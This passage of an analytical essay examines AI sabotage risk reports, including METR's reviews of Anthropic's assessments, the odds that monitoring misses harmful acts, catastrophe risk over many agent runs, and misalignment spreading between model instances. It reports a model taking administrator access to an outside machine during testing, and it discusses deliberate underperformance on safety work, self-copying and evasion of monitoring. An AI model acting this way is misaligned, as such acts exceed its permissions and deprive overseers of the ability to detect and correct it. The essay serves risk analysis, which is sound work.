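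thezvi also disputes Anthropic's claim that its eight pathways are sufficient. The company chose the pathways and then explained why it had each one under control, which is weak evidence about dangers it didn't think of. He adds that Anthropic overlooked real attacks in its own evaluations until it went back to look for them, so he doubts that it would notice other trouble promptly.

### What METR accepted

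METR reviewed the first two assessments with access to text that Anthropic had removed from the public versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low and "mostly" agreed that the model lacked dangerous goals that were stable across interactions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a separate report on Opus 4.6 that was nearly identical to the sabotage section of the February report. METR again agreed with the rating but had two major objections. First, Opus 4.6 may have recognised that some tests were tests, which weakens the evidence about its goals. Second, the main evidence about the limits of its abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's staff.

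Both reviews accepted that a low risk on every listed pathway would mean a low risk of sabotage overall. That inference is reasonable for sabotage but doesn't extend to accidents, which were outside the scope of both reviews.

METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in March 2026 if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In January, an early version of the model had taken administrator access to an outside machine during an evaluation, but nobody discovered this until August. The incident happened in testing, so METR's statement about public use was accurate. But since an incident can go undiscovered for seven months, a few weeks without known incidents is weak evidence that none occurred.

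### The case for relying on consistency

Suppose that people notice 5% of a model's harmful acts. If a plan requires 100 such acts, and people notice each one independently, the chance that they all escape notice is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

Anthropic says that a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead the company to withdraw a model from important work or modify it heavily. Even weak monitoring can therefore be a good defence against a model that has to keep misbehaving.

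An isolated act may also do little damage. Anthropic estimated that a model that deliberately did poor work on selected safety tasks would probably not make an experiment take more than four times as long. Corrupting a later model's training data would take far more text than one session produces. Researchers could reverse most of the harm from a sabotaged experiment if they caught it reasonably soon, and catching one attempt would lead them to look for others.

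Small failures can serve as warnings. If an agent makes 1,000 harmless mistakes for every dangerous one, and people notice 5% of the harmless ones, they will see about 50 warnings for each dangerous mistake. The PyPI incident was one such warning, and Anthropic changed its monitoring and testing afterwards.

These are good reasons to expect that a model without a lasting goal would fail on most of the eight pathways. They are much weaker for a release that spreads by itself. A plan that requires only one act has a 95% chance of escaping notice, and even if someone notices, it may be too late to help, as it was with the Slammer worm.

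### One success in many runs

Let p be the chance that a single run starts a self-propagating catastrophe. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p. If runs are independent, the chance that n runs all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this to a million runs a day for a year, or 365 million runs. The number of runs is only illustrative.

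| Chance per run | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 97% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 31% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 3.6% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.4% |

To keep the yearly chance below 1%, a developer would have to show that p was below about 1 in 36 billion. No developer could run enough tests to show that directly.

The record of past runs can't rule out a dangerous rate either. If n runs have passed without a catastrophe, the highest plausible chance of one per run is about 3/n, because at that rate n runs would pass without one only about 5% of the time. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no self-propagating catastrophe, so the limit is about 1 in 160 million. At that rate, a million runs a day would have a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. The true rate may be zero, or so low that it hardly matters, but the search can't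 establish that. Counting every developer's runs would lower the limit, but nobody publishes the total.

#### Why p is unknown

The chance differs between runs, so a single value of p is only an average over models, tasks and levels of access. An agent that formats spreadsheets on an isolated machine has practically no chance of starting a worm, while one that prepares updates for a widely used program has a greater chance. The average therefore depends heavily on how many agents have that kind of access.

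The value of p also depends on the environment. A new flaw in a popular program can raise p overnight even if the model doesn't change, and a patch can lower it again.

Developers could try to estimate p by multiplying the chances of four steps: harmful behaviour, release, sustained spread and catastrophic scale. They have some data on the first step, mostly from artificial tests, and very little on the second. The last two depend on other people's computers and defences, which no developer can measure alone.

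#### Why runs are not independent

Instances of a model share the same training and often the same software. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model has a flaw that makes one run in 10,000 dangerous, and otherwise no run is dangerous. The average chance per run is one in a million. If a million runs were independent, the chance of at least one dangerous run would be 63%. Because any flaw would be shared, the chance is about 1%, but if the flaw exists, about 100 of the million runs will be dangerous.

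The expected number of dangerous runs is the same whether or not the runs share flaws, so shared flaws make bad years rarer but much worse. A hundred releases in many places would be harder to contain than one.

After a serious incident, developers may also withdraw the model, and companies may patch the software it exploited. These responses would lower p for later runs, so the formula would overstate the danger over a long period, but they would come too late if the first incident were the catastrophe.

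### Accidents without a consistent goal

The many-runs argument applies even to a model with no harmful goals, as long as it sometimes fails badly. *The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues, predicts "industrial accidents", which would be failures of this kind.

Their measure, error-incoherence, distinguishes inconsistent errors from consistent ones. Suppose the right answer to a question is 50. One model always answers 60, and another answers 40 half the time and 60 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first model scores 0 because its error is all bias. The second model's answers average 50, so its error is all variance and it scores 1.

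The paper's main result is that models' errors became less coherent the longer they spent reasoning and acting. If this holds for deployed agents, longer runs are more likely to fail in ways nobody has seen before, and such failures are harder to test for in advance.

Forecasting catastrophe from these measurements is open to several objections. Behaviour that varies between runs can still serve a fixed aim. For example, an agent that tried to rob a different bank in each run would look incoherent to someone who recorded only which bank it chose. A model can also be erratic on most tasks but consistent in one dangerous situation, as Mythos 5 was in Anthropic's simulations of the 2026 incidents.

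Even if the forecast is right, it offers little reassurance about single runs. If an answer of 60 starts a worm, the second model in the example starts a worm in half of its attempts. A low chance of consistent misbehaviour reduces the danger from pathways that need many acts, but it barely changes the danger from a single accident.

### Can an inconsistent start become consistent?

All these arguments rest on the assumption that a model's consistency is fixed before deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that consistency may change after deployment begins. An instance with largely harmless aims might develop a dangerous aim in an unusual situation that testing never covered, perhaps during an especially ambitious task. It could then pass that aim to other instances, deliberately or by accident, through shared code, stored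 notes or the internet.

Redwood's example is xAI's Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood treats this as a character trait that began as a fluke and spread during use. Agents given an ambitious long-term goal would have an additional reason to spread that goal, because they would be more likely to succeed with more instances working towards it.

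If each misaligned instance makes more than one other instance misaligned on average, the reproduction number is above one, and misalignment can spread until many instances share the goal. AgentWorm is evidence that text can spread between agents in this way, although its instructions came from researchers, not from the agents.

Redwood considers the spread of ideas between instances the most plausible near-term route to consistent, hostile misalignment, but still quite unlikely with current models, which are too unreliable and too poor at long-term planning. In its February report, Anthropic was fairly confident that it would catch such spread, because a person would probably have come across an idea by the time it had reached hundreds of instances over a few days. The Hugging Face intrusion, in which about 700 agents joined an attack through a shared message board, is a reason for less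 confidence, although it involved another company's models and safeguards.

If Redwood is right, the consistency premise could be true and still give little reassurance. A catastrophe might require many instances to pursue the same harmful goal, but a single bounded run could start them doing so. Tests before release would accurately show that the model had no such goal at the time.

Redwood Research found that Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos handled the danger of misalignment spreading between instances reasonably well, though the report's overall assessment of risk did not refer back to it. Redwood found no discussion of this danger in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's for Gemini 3.1, xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 or Meta's safety report on Muse Spark. A document that omits this danger could still consider a worm that an agent released by mistake.

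None of Anthropic's listed pathways is a self-propagating accident. The closest is a model that copies itself to an outside server, and in February Anthropic thought that even a successful copy had relatively little potential to cause catastrophic harm. thezvi rejects that argument as applied to Anthropic's newer internal model, which is considerably more capable than Opus 4.6.
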